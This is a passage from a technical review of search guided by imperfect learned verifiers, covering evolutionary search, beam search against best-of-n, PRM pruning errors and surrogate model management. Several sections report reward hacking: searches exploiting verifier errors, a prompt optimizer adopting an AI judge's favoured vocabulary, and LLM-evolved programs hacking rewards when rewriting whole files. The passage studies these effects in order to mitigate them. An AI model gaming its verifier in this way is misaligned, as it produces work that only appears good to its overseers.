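This is the most direct evidence on crossover, but it measures how good the final sequences were, not how much of their predicted value was error. The adjustable surrogate couldn't show crossover spreading errors, because its error depends on how far a sequence is from the measured ones and not on which parts the sequence contains. A child therefore can't inherit an overrated part. The learned surrogate can overrate particular parts, but new measurements in every round would have exposed many of those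 errors. AdaLead had no new measurements to correct such errors in the virus-shell experiment, where most of its late designs failed.

*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* also found little sign that genetic search is especially prone to exploitation, this time in the design of drug-like molecules. It re-examined an earlier finding that optimized molecules scored much better on the learned model guiding the search than on separate control models. It tested Graph GA, a genetic algorithm that recombines molecules, and two other kinds of optimizer. On two datasets where the guiding and control models agreed before the search, their scores did not diverge much during it. Most of the gap in the earlier finding apparently existed before the search began. However, control models trained on similar data may share the guiding model's errors, and the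 comparison did not isolate the effect of crossover.

### Evolutionary search for images and video

He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, tested EvoSearch, a population-based search guided by learned reward models. EvoSearch uses selection and mutation but no crossover, so its results apply to population-based search but not to crossover. Like the small-step image searches in the previous section, it changes the noise that a generator turns into a picture, but it starts from many noise patterns.

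1. Draw a set of random noise patterns, generate a finished picture from each and score it.
2. Carry over a few of the highest scorers unchanged.
3. Choose the remaining parents by tournament and mutate them.
4. Repeat with the new population, moving on to half-finished pictures in later generations.

For the initial noise, the mutation is

$$x_{\text{child}} = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\; x_{\text{parent}} + \beta\,\epsilon$$

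where ε is fresh random noise and β is 0.3. The child's noise has a correlation of 0.95 with its parent's. The square root keeps the overall size of the noise normal, which guards against one of the ways that gradient ascent can leave the generator's distribution.

For video, the learned verifier was VideoReward, which rates visual quality, motion and how well the video matches the prompt. He and colleagues then evaluated the selected videos on six groups of measures that had not guided the search, including realistic physics and human anatomy. They compared EvoSearch with best-of-n and with particle sampling, which repeatedly copies promising half-finished videos and discards the others. These are the averages over the six groups:

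| Video generator | No search | Best-of-n | Particle sampling | EvoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 1.3B | 46.6 | 47.0 | 45.4 | 48.7 |
| HunyuanVideo 13B | 47.6 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 49.5 |

EvoSearch also reached the highest VideoReward scores, so its better results on the outside measures don't come from optimizing less. Human annotators preferred its videos to those from the two other methods on visual quality, motion, match to the prompt and overall quality.

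The outside measures show some losses. With Wan, EvoSearch's average gain came entirely from composition, the ability to show impossible combinations such as an owl with a tiger's body. That score rose from 38.1 to 51.6, while the average of the other five groups fell from 48.3 to 48.1. Wan's physics score fell from 64.4 to 57.5 with EvoSearch and to 56.1 with best-of-n. With HunyuanVideo, EvoSearch raised the physics score from 56.1 to 61.5, while best-of-n lowered it to 47.6.

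He et al. argue that EvoSearch reduces reward hacking because it preserves diversity. They generated ten images for each of ten prompts and measured how far apart the images were in the feature space of an image-recognition model. The average distance was 1.34 for EvoSearch, 0.94 for particle sampling and 0.62 for best-of-n, and EvoSearch also had the highest reward. These results fit their explanation but don't test it, because they didn't vary diversity while holding the rest of the search fixed.

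Their ablations covered only the population sizes and the points at which the search mutates pictures. A small initial population lowered the reward considerably, while other settings mattered less. But they judged these variations by ImageReward, the same verifier that guided the search, so the ablations can't show whether a larger population reduces exploitation.

### Evolutionary search with language models

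Mind Evolution, the planning program by Lee and colleagues, solved 95.6% of the problems on a travel-planning test, compared with 55.6% for best-of-n with up to 800 samples and 82.8% for repeated revision of separate plans. It uses exact checkers, so these results show how strongly such a search can optimize, but not whether it would exploit a learned verifier. With a learned verifier, the same search could find plans that score well only because of the verifier's errors.

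Crossover may not be the main reason for Mind Evolution's advantage over best-of-n. The checker also produces comments on what is wrong with each plan, and best-of-n does not use them. Adding these comments raised Mind Evolution's success rate from 76.1% to 91.1%. The method combines crossover and mutation in a single prompt, and Lee and colleagues did not test them separately.

They did test the population structure, on trip-planning problems with ten cities. With 800 plans in total, four islands solved 87.5% of the problems and a single population solved 77.4%. Ten generations also did better than five generations of twice the size, which solved 82.5%. Using 13 slightly smaller generations lowered the rate to 85.0%.

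The islands might not help as much with a learned verifier. After each generation, the program copies each island's five best plans to the next island. Every three generations, it also replaces the two islands with the lowest average scores. The copying could spread an overrated plan, and the replacement could eliminate islands whose plans don't yet exploit the verifier's flaw.

Mutation alone can exploit a learned verifier. In Wahi's example, a prompt adopted an AI judge's favoured vocabulary, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimizer making this kind of change. The optimizer's judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

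The size of each change also matters. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which used language models to evolve computer programs, found that reward hacking was more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file instead of making limited edits. Its scores came from running the programs, not from a learned verifier. But a language model performing crossover also usually writes a whole new answer, so an experiment comparing crossover with small mutations would have to separate the effect of having two parents from the effect of making a larger change.

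Bidirectional Evolutionary Search (Xu and colleagues) uses different scorers for different tasks. For geometry problems such as packing circles into a square, it computes the objective exactly and adds progress checks that the language model writes. For maths and programming, the language model writes all the checks. A learned scorer guided the search only in the experiment on questions that need several web-style searches, where the aim was to collect training examples.

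That scorer divides a question into sub-questions and uses a text-embedding model to measure how similar in meaning they are to the candidate's search queries. The candidate gets credit for a sub-question if one of its queries is similar enough, even if the search didn't find the answer. In a sample of 192 cases, 22% of these credits were wrong according to a stronger language model.

The rule for choosing parents could bring such errors together. It favours pairs that cover different sub-questions, and it counts a sub-question as covered if either parent has credit for it. If each parent has credit for a different sub-question and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one credit is wrong is 39%. In this experiment, the program also checked final answers against known correct ones, so a wrong credit could waste effort but couldn't make a wrong final answer count as correct.

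With a 14-billion-parameter model, the method solved 49.4% of competition maths problems, compared with 43.3% for Monte Carlo tree search. With a 4-billion-parameter model, both solved 30.0%. The tree search used a different scorer, a language model prompted to grade steps, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the search from that of the scorer.

The ablation doesn't isolate crossover either. On logic puzzles, Xu and colleagues removed crossover together with three other operations: merging two answers, transplanting a single step and deleting a step. Results got worse, but they measured how useful the search was for training a model and checked final answers against the known solutions.

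## Why does tree search often gain less than best-of-n from the same verifier?

Tree search relies on the verifier more often than best-of-n does, and for harder judgements. It uses the verifier to discard partial answers before it is clear where they lead, and beam search never returns to one it has discarded. Best-of-n finishes every answer and then uses the verifier once, to choose among them. However, tree search concentrates on promising partial answers, which helps when the generator seldom writes a correct answer unaided. Some published comparisons favor tree search and others favor best-of-n, depending on the verifier, the problems and the budget.

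### Pruning errors compound

If a correct partial answer survives each round of pruning with probability 0.95, and the rounds are independent, it survives ten rounds with probability 0.60 and twenty with probability 0.36. Errors that persist from step to step compound less. For example, if the verifier underrates one method of solution throughout and judges everything else correctly, a path that survives the first round will probably survive the rest.

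Compounding doesn't always make tree search worse. Suppose a problem has ten steps and any wrong step ruins the answer. When at least one candidate is correct, the verifier picks a correct one 95% of the time, whether the candidates are steps or finished answers. The step-by-step search writes 16 or 64 versions of each step and keeps one, so it produces as much text as best-of-16 or best-of-64. The table gives the chance of a correct final answer.

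| Chance that the generator gets a step right | Best-of-16 | Best of 16 at each step | Best-of-64 | Best of 64 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (hard problem) | 35% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.9 (easy problem) | 95% | 60% | 95% | 60% |

On the hard problem, only 2.8% of the generator's complete answers are correct, so a sample of 16 often contains none. The step-by-step search almost always has a correct step to choose from, so only the verifier's mistakes limit it. A larger budget doesn't remove those mistakes, but it makes best-of-n more likely to sample a correct answer, so best-of-n overtakes the step-by-step search.

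Snell and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2024 with a PaLM 2 model on competition maths. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 generations, and it often ended up performing worse. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the generator solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search was consistently better on the third and fourth levels, and no method made much progress on the hardest. Choosing the search settings by difficulty nearly matched best-of-n while using a quarter as many generations.

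Some failures were clear cases of verifier exploitation, where the search found solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content or were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, which scores each step by extending it a little further, generally did worst at equal budgets. Snell and colleagues suggest this is because the extensions use up budget and because a stronger optimizer exploits the PRM more, but their comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

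### Scores for unfinished answers

A partial answer is harder to score than a complete one because its value depends on steps that the generator hasn't written yet. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured the difference in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and the PRM released with it. Near the end of a solution, the PRM's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer, compared with about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

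They then compared search methods on 23 sets of maths problems. The *p*-values come from paired tests comparing each method's accuracy with that of best-of-8 across the problem sets.

| Method | Mean accuracy | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | – |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 0.19 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.04 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 0.04 |
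| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.99 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | below 0.001 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) were not measurably worse than best-of-8, but they generated considerably more text. MCTS had almost the same average rank as best-of-8, so its lower mean probably comes from a few problem sets.

Optimizing the step scores harder didn't help. Greedy search, which keeps only the best-scoring step each time, gained nothing from choosing among 20 candidates instead of 6. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling steps until the expected improvement in score no longer outweighs a penalty for sampling more. It reached 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on the size of the penalty, and was significantly worse than best-of-8 both times.

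The generator was not the main obstacle, because at least one of eight independent answers was correct in 79.8% of cases. A perfect verifier would therefore have raised best-of-8 accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. The PRM's scores also predicted correctness less well on problem types outside its training data.

Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial answer in the tree, whatever its length. It therefore compares scores from early and late steps, although the PRM's scores aren't equally reliable at different depths. It also finished fewer answers than the other methods, so misleading scores may not fully explain its poor result.

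### A limit on beam width

Dalal and colleagues derived a limit on how many candidates a search should compare at once. They assume that one of *n* candidates is correct and that its average score is Δ higher than that of the wrong ones. They also assume that each score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ.

The correct candidate's average lead is Δ, but selection inflates the highest of the *n* − 1 wrong scores by about σ√(2 log(*n* − 1)). The lead disappears when

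$$\Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For Δ/σ of 1, 2 and 3, the limit is about 3, 8 and 91 candidates, respectively. Their version of beam search with width *k* gives *k* partial answers *k* continuations each, so it compares *k*² candidates. The width can therefore be at most 1, 2 and 9, respectively.

The predicted decline comes from assuming that there is only one correct candidate, however many the search draws. Every extra candidate is then wrong, so accuracy would fall even without a verifier: a random pick would be right half the time with two candidates and 1% of the time with a hundred. Past the limit, the correct candidate is still more likely to get the highest score than any particular wrong one, so selecting by score still beats picking at random from the same pool.

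Candidates from a real generator are different, because extra draws bring extra correct candidates too. Suppose that a fixed share *p* is correct, and measure scores from the average wrong candidate in units of σ. The odds that a candidate with score *s* is correct are then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\left(\Delta s - \frac{\Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

These odds rise with the score. If one candidate in ten is correct and Δ is 1, a candidate that scores 2 has a 33% chance of being correct, and one that scores 4 has a 79% chance. Drawing more candidates raises the top score, and with it the chance that the winner is correct, so the decline disappears.

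Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a single correct candidate is the hardest case and describe their limit as conservative. A beam also loses the correct path only if at least *k* wrong candidates outscore it, not just one. The square-root approximation makes the limit more conservative still. For Δ/σ = 2, it predicts that the best wrong score matches the correct one at 8 candidates, but this actually happens at about 28. The formula can therefore suggest that a narrow beam is safe, but it gives little reason to expect harm from a wider one.

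The experiment used 5,975 questions in ten subjects, three generators and beam widths from 1 to 4. At width 1 the search makes no selection. The search scored candidates with either a PRM or perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the generator. Lower perplexity gave a higher score.

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
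| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The choice of scorer clearly matters, but these results don't confirm the formula. With the PRM, all three generators did best at width 4, so the experiment never reached a width where accuracy fell. With perplexity, two of them did worse than with no selection. Independent noise can't cause that, because at worst it makes the choice random, and a randomly chosen sample is as good as a single sample. If these drops are real, perplexity must favour wrong steps, perhaps because they are fluent or repetitive. The standard error for Llama at width 4 was 3.4 points, so the size of its drop is uncertain. The experiment also had no best-of-n baseline.

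Dalal and colleagues suggest checking score margins before widening a search. In high-school biology, with Mistral and perplexity, the top two candidates' scores were within 0.1 of each other in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. In one case, the search chose a wrong path over a correct one because of a 0.009 difference. Small margins suggest that the scorer can hardly tell the leading candidates apart, but they also occur when two candidates are equally good, and a large margin can come from a large scoring error.

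With a good scorer, search can benefit from more candidates per step than this experiment used. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a language model to choose each action in multi-step computer tasks. As the number of candidate actions increased from one to nine, the success rate rose steadily from 48.7% to 55.7% on one benchmark and from 49.8% to 54.3% on another.

### How often a wrong opening wins

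*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) includes the number of correct candidates in its formula. A partial answer is viable if some continuation reaches the correct result. A step has *N*\* viable candidates and *N*<sup>−</sup> non-viable ones. Each score is the true value plus a bounded bias and independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise is added.

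Greedy search certainly fails if the noise leaves every viable candidate below some cutoff and lifts at least one non-viable candidate above it. For any choice of λ, which sets the cutoff, the probability of failure is therefore at least

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^*}\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^-}\right]$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below *z*. With 16 candidates and Γ = 2σ, the best choice of λ gives a failure rate of at least 20% if one candidate is viable, but only about 2% if four are. A weak generator is dangerous for this reason: it supplies few viable candidates and many rivals that might get lucky.

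A wider beam, which keeps *w* candidates, fails only if none of them is viable, so the bracket in the formula becomes the probability that at least *w* non-viable candidates pass the cutoff. In the example with one viable candidate, keeping four candidates instead of one lowers the guaranteed failure rate from 20% to 5%.

Joo and Klabjan also prove that these risks compound over the steps. If the failure rate were at least 2% at every step, at most 67% of searches would still be on a viable path after 20 steps. But the proof gives only minimum failure rates for beam search, and there is no corresponding proof for best-of-n.

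### Maximin selection

The noise in that proof is independent between candidates, but real verifiers often make similar mistakes on similar texts. A beam full of near-copies can then fail all at once. Joo and Klabjan propose a selection rule that takes this into account:

1. Write four continuations of each partial answer in the beam and score them all with the PRM.
2. Represent each candidate by the PRM's internal activations, and calculate a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair.
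3. Set a penalty weight *B* according to how much the PRM's scores vary from step to step within an answer.
4. Choose the set of *m* candidates with the largest value of

$$\sum_{i} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}$$

5. Extend the chosen candidates and repeat.

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the PRM score of candidate *i*, *K*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the similarity between chosen candidates *i* and *j*, and each candidate has a similarity of 1 with itself. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the program builds sets one candidate at a time, with some randomness, and then swaps members of each set as long as this improves it.

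If the PRM's errors vary smoothly, so that similar candidates have similar errors, the penalty equals the largest total error that the chosen set could have. The rule therefore maximizes the lowest true total consistent with the scores, which is why it is called "maximin". Suppose *B* is 0.5 and the search must keep two candidates. Two near-copies with scores of 0.90 and 0.88 have a penalized total of 1.78 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.78. Replacing the second with an unrelated candidate that scores 0.70 gives 1.60 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.89, so the rule selects the more varied pair.

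The tests covered two small generators, four sets of maths problems and budgets of 16 and 64 parallel answers, which makes 16 combinations. Ordinary PRM-guided beam search did worse than best-of-n in nine of them, better in five and equally well in two. With the Phi-3.5 generator, beam search was behind or level at a budget of 16 and ahead at 64, the reverse of what Snell and colleagues found, so a larger budget doesn't always favour best-of-n.

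Maximin selection matched or beat best-of-n in all 16 combinations. Joo and Klabjan state that it improves on ordinary beam search by 17% to 35% on average, but the relative gains calculated from their results table are about 3% to 28%. Much of that improvement comes from two AIME competition sets of only 30 problems each, where a rise in accuracy from 8.9% to 16.7% is a relative gain of 88%. On the two larger sets, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4.

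Maximin selection was also more robust to noise. On 100 problems, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores reduced the accuracy of ordinary beam search by 12.7% of its original value, compared with 1.4% for maximin selection.

### Losing the correct paths

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) shows how quickly a beam can lose correct solutions. The paper measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct. It compares beam search with repeated sampling, which draws the same number of complete solutions without a verifier. The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter generators and two kinds of verifier, a PRM and a model that estimates the probability of reaching the correct answer.

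With one returned solution, beam search was far ahead of repeated sampling, in one setting by more than 20 percentage points. As the number of returned solutions grew, repeated sampling caught up and passed it. On the MATH benchmark, with the probability-estimating verifier, repeated sampling passed beam search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32, even though beam search generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept.

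Beam search fell further behind on harder and less familiar problems. With the same verifier and the DeepSeekMath generator, beam search with 32 solutions trailed by 3.1 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 23.9 on the hardest. When the hardest level was missing from the training data, the gap grew to 32.8 points. Snell and colleagues had found beam search most useful on fairly hard problems, but they measured the accuracy of one chosen answer.

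Yu and colleagues' results show that beam search discards correct solutions that repeated sampling keeps. High coverage is useful only if something can later identify the correct solution, such as a proof checker or unit tests. Best-of-n would have to pick one of the 32 solutions with the same imperfect verifier, so the results don't show that it would return a better answer than beam search.

To find out where beam search lost valid paths, the researchers completed each partial answer several times and counted it as valid if any attempt ended correctly. In 77% to 89% of the failures they analysed, the search had generated a valid path but then discarded all the valid candidates at some step. They also tested the first selection step alone, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid opening, but the verifier's success at keeping one barely improved,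 levelled off or fell. If the share of valid openings were fixed and the verifier's errors were independent and equal in size, its success should have kept improving, so the real errors must have been of a more harmful kind.

Tree search did better when it relied less on the verifier's ranking. Instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates, Yu and colleagues drew eight at random, favouring higher scores. Even when the draw was close to uniform, the search kept a valid path more often, by 1.6 points on grade-school problems and 11.2 points on unfamiliar hard ones. The top eight may have been too similar to each other, while a random eight were more likely to include a different approach.

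### Final scores and second chances

Search methods that score only finished answers avoid the least reliable scores, which are those given to partial answers. In Cinquin and colleagues' version of MCTS, the PRM scores an answer only after the generator has completed it, so an opening that looks poor can recover if its completions score well. This probably explains why MCTS had the best average rank among the tree searches. Beam search is more likely to drop such an opening, but it keeps several partial answers, so a path can survive one mediocre score.

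Yu and colleagues tested the same idea within beam search. They had the generator finish each partial answer once, then ranked the partial answers by the verifier's scores for the finished versions. This raised the success rate of pruning by 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points compared with scoring the partial answers directly. The same verifier produced both scores, so the gain came from scoring finished answers instead of partial ones. But finishing every candidate requires generating much more text, and the search can still go wrong if the verifier overrates a complete wrong answer.

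A search can also use late information by backtracking. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) illustrates this with a verifier whose scores are one step late, so each score reflects everything except the newest step. This verifier can't help choose the next step because it gives every candidate the same score. One step later, its score shows whether the last choice was good, but a search that only moves forward can't go back and change that choice.

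Their algorithm, VGB, walks randomly through the tree of partial answers, either adding a step or deleting the latest one with probabilities that depend on the verifier and the generator. They proved that, for a broad class of errors in the partial scores, this walk keeps the harm from those errors from growing with the length of the answer. If the scores for finished answers are exact, the walk eventually produces finished answers in the right proportions even when the partial scores are inaccurate.

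*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) measured how much a language model gains from deleting the last few tokens before continuing. The experiment used partial outputs where the model had previously gotten the next token wrong. When the model simply continued, 33% of its completions were correct, compared with 37% when it first deleted one token and 79% when it deleted eight. The program forced these deletions, so the result shows the benefit of backtracking at the right moment, but a verifier would still have to recognize that moment.

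The most recent comparison favours tree search. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each method a target of 16 finished answers per problem. They also tested their own method, Width-Limited Tree Search, which extends one partial answer at a time, can return to earlier ones, and limits how many it keeps at each depth. Each row of the table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks.

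| Generator and verifier | Best-of-16 | Beam search | MCTS | Width-limited search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with a trained PRM | 54.3% | 56.9% | 56.1% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B judging itself | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B judging itself | 30.7% | 34.4% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-14B judging itself | 38.8% | 40.7% | 41.2% | 45.7% |

Beam search beat best-of-16 in every row, even when Llama scored its own work unreliably. In that row, however, most of the gain came from a single small benchmark, and beam search did slightly worse than best-of-16 on another. The methods also generated different amounts of text for the same number of finished answers. With the trained PRM, beam search generated 69% as much text as best-of-16, while MCTS generated 430%.

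Xu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the modest gains of MCTS to how it allocates its search budget. The tree branches so quickly that MCTS uses most of the budget on the early steps, and the generator then has to finish the answers in a single pass. MCTS can therefore gain less than it could even when it doesn't exploit the verifier's errors.

On the benchmarks tested, width-limited search gained more from trying different openings than from being able to return to old ones. With Qwen3-14B, the basic version, which can return to old openings, averaged 41.7%, one point above beam search. Once an answer is finished, the full version also deletes the remaining partial answers that share its opening, which makes room for different approaches. That change alone raised the average to 44.9%. Stopping early when several finished answers agreed brought it to 45.7%.

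## How often must the verifier be checked or retrained during the search?

How often the verifier must be checked or retrained depends mostly on how far the search can move between checks and whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. In engineering tests with random errors, a search did well with only one true evaluation every 30 generations. Long unchecked runs are riskier with learned verifiers because they tend to repeat their mistakes. In two experiments, retraining the verifier on fresh data brought only small gains after the third round.

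Engineers who can run some true evaluations spread them over the search and refit the surrogate to the results. Jin notes that this practice is called "model management" in conventional optimization and "evolution control" in evolutionary computation. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002), in *A Framework for Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions*, studied it on two benchmark problems and found that an evolutionary search converges to the wrong answer if the surrogate has false optima. They described two kinds of control: individual-based control, which runs true evaluations on some candidates in a generation, and generation-based control, which runs them on whole generations and uses only the surrogate for others. Jin and Rasheed (2005), in *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, trace generation-based control to work from 1998 and 1999.

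### Three ways to spend true evaluations

Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) compared three strategies in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*. Screening, which engineers call pre-selection, measures a candidate before it can become a parent.

1. Produce offspring by crossover and mutation.
2. Use the surrogate to predict whether each one is better than its parent.
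3. Discard those with a negative prediction and give the rest a true evaluation.
4. Replace the parent only if the measurement confirms that the offspring is better.
5. Add the measurements to the surrogate's training data, refit it and repeat.

Partial checking, a form of individual-based control, measures only the best-ranked part of each generation.

1. Produce offspring, and rank them together with their parents by predicted value.
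2. Give the top of the ranking a true evaluation.
3. Choose the next generation, using measured values where they exist and predictions for the rest.
4. Refit the surrogate and repeat.

In long runs, the surrogate evaluates many generations on its own. Hanawa and colleagues class these runs as generation-based control, although they measure one candidate at the end instead of a whole generation.

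1. Evolve the population for a fixed number of generations using predictions alone.
2. Give the candidate with the best prediction a true evaluation.
3. Refit the surrogate and repeat.

The harm an overrated candidate does varies widely across these procedures. Screening wastes one true evaluation on it and then drops it. Under partial checking, it can become a parent if it ranks just below the candidates that get measured. If the search runs for a long time without true evaluations, it can produce descendants for dozens of generations.

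Screening therefore gives the best protection. Tong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surrogate Models in Evolutionary Single-Objective Optimization* that it lets the search converge to the true optimum, because every surviving candidate has a measured value. They describe a similar rule for particle swarm optimization, in which candidates move towards the best positions found so far. A new position that seems better than a current best must be confirmed by a true evaluation before replacing it.

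But Hao, Zhang and Zhou (2024) argue in *Un-evaluated Solutions May Be Valuable in Expensive Optimization* that screening saves few true evaluations when it measures as many candidates as the population holds. If a program instead measures one candidate per generation and keeps only measured ones, it can replace just one member of the population at a time, so the next offspring look much like the last. Hao and colleagues let some unmeasured candidates with good predictions become parents, and their search did better than standard surrogate-assisted methods. The same rule would let an overrated candidate into the population, so it depends on the surrogate being mostly right.

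There is no general answer to how many candidates need measuring, but there are some old data points. Jin and Rasheed report a test on the 12-dimensional Ackley function, which has many local optima, with 3 parents and 12 offspring per generation. The program had to measure about half the offspring to converge correctly when it chose those with the best predictions. Choosing offspring at random was less efficient.

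*Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks* (Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, 2005) tested real neural-network surrogates and refitted them throughout the search. Screening produced 24 offspring per generation, measured the 12 with the best predictions and chose parents only from those 12. Partial checking produced 12 offspring and measured 6. Two other methods grouped the offspring into clusters and measured one from each cluster. Each method had 1,200 true evaluations and was run 20 times on each of three functions.

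Screening was the most stable method. On the Ackley function, it beat a search without a surrogate in nearly all of the 20 runs, while the other methods' results varied widely. On a simple bowl-shaped function, every method except partial checking improved significantly on the search without a surrogate. On the Rosenbrock function, a long curved valley, none did so until the researchers also let the network's structure adapt. They suspected that the fixed network had too few hidden neurons to fit that function, a problem that refitting can't fix.

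### How accurate must the surrogate be?

Hanawa and colleagues built an artificial surrogate so that they could vary accuracy without changing anything else. It compares two candidates by their true values and then reverses the answer with a fixed probability. At an accuracy of 1.0 it is always right, and at 0.5 it is right half the time. They ran each strategy at accuracies from 0.5 to 1.0 on six standard benchmark functions, in 10 and 30 dimensions, with 2,000 true evaluations per run and 21 trials. The true values used by the surrogate didn't count towards the 2,000.

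The population had 40 members. Partial checking measured 20 candidates per generation, and long runs measured one candidate every 30 generations.

| Accuracy | Screening | Partial checking | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About the same as no surrogate | Best of the three | Worst, with one exception |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Improves steadily with accuracy | Little change above 0.7 | Usually best or level with the best |
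| 1.0 | Beats long runs on three of the six functions | Usually behind screening | Better than or level with screening on the other three |

The exception at an accuracy of 0.5 was the 30-dimensional version of one function. After finer tests, Hanawa and colleagues recommended partial checking for accuracies up to 0.56, long runs from 0.57 to 0.99, and screening only when the surrogate is perfect.

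The threshold can be as low as 0.57 because long runs allow many more generations within the same budget. In 30 dimensions, the initial sample uses 150 true evaluations and leaves 1,850, which is enough for about 46 generations with no surrogate, about 92 with partial checking, and 55,500 with long runs. Over that many generations, even a slight tendency to prefer better candidates adds up. At 0.5 there is no such tendency, and the population changes at random.

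Screening with a surrogate that guesses at random does no such harm, because it discards a random half of the offspring and measures the rest, so each true evaluation is worth as much as it would be without a surrogate. Screening improves with every gain in accuracy, because each wrong rejection loses a good candidate. In the other two strategies, however, the perfect surrogate sometimes did worse than one with an accuracy of 0.8 or 0.9. Hanawa and colleagues suggest that a few errors preserve diversity by keeping inferior candidates in the population.

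These thresholds don't carry over to learned verifiers, which mostly repeat the same errors on the same inputs. The artificial surrogate makes new random errors in every comparison, so no search can systematically exploit them. It is also never updated with the true evaluations, so the experiment compares checking schedules but doesn't test retraining.

The thresholds could be badly misleading. The robot-drawer verifier that Bakshi and Bose trained on 500 comparisons met the accuracy threshold for long runs, but choosing actions with it did worse than choosing them at random.

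### Adjusting the interval as the search goes on

A fixed interval between checks works poorly when the surrogate's accuracy changes during the search. Jin warns in a survey that it can cause strong oscillations when the surrogate's errors are large. The obvious alternative is to check more often after a check finds large errors.

*Approximate fitness functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2002), a patent application for designing aerodynamic parts such as blades, describes a search that runs in cycles. Each cycle uses the surrogate for some generations and ends with a true evaluation. The program then compares predicted with measured values, refits the surrogate and uses the size of the error to decide how often the next cycle will call the true function. Only the surrogate's accuracy near the current population matters for this decision. Errors on designs far from the population do no immediate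 damage, and it is hardly possible to build a surrogate that is accurate everywhere when there are many dimensions.

Trust regions control distance instead of time. A trust region is the neighbourhood in which the program is willing to rely on the surrogate. Jin and Rasheed describe a version for local search that starts with the range of the data used to fit the surrogate. The search picks the best predicted point inside the region, measures it and calculates

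$$\rho = \frac{\text{measured gain}}{\text{predicted gain}}$$

Suppose the surrogate predicts that a move will improve a design by 2.0, but a true evaluation shows a gain of 0.3. The ratio of measured to predicted gain is 0.15, so most of the predicted gain was error. The program can keep the new design because it is still an improvement. But it shrinks the largest allowed step, say from 1.0 to 0.5, and refits the surrogate before moving again. If the measured gain had been 1.9, the ratio would have been 0.95 and the program could have allowed a longer step. If the design had got worse, the program would have gone back to the old one.

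A trust region suits hill climbing particularly well. The damage in the earlier examples came from many uphill steps in a row with no measurement, and a trust region interrupts the climb as soon as the predicted gains stop being real. However, it requires a true evaluation per move. The conservative training of Trabucco and colleagues needs no new measurements because it lowers scores at the points a climber reaches.

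A trust region also needs a distance measure under which nearby candidates have similar quality. This is a reasonable assumption for turbine blade shapes, but changing one symbol in a mathematical proof can make it wrong, so limiting the number of edits would give much weaker protection.

### Why labels from the search are worth more

A new label is most useful where the search is about to rely on the verifier. In the earlier one-number example, the true reward was *x* − *x*²/4, but the verifier's score was *x* because it had learned from candidates near zero. A hill climber that reaches *x* = 5 gets a score of 5 and a true reward of −1.25. If developers measure the true reward of that one candidate and refit a verifier of the form *x* − *bx*², they get the correct value, *b* = 0.25, and the next climb stops at the true optimum, *x* = 2.

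More labels near zero would have helped far less. At *x* = 0.1, the squared term changes the true reward by only 0.0025, which a little measurement noise would hide. The search had already found where the error was large, so locating it took no extra work.

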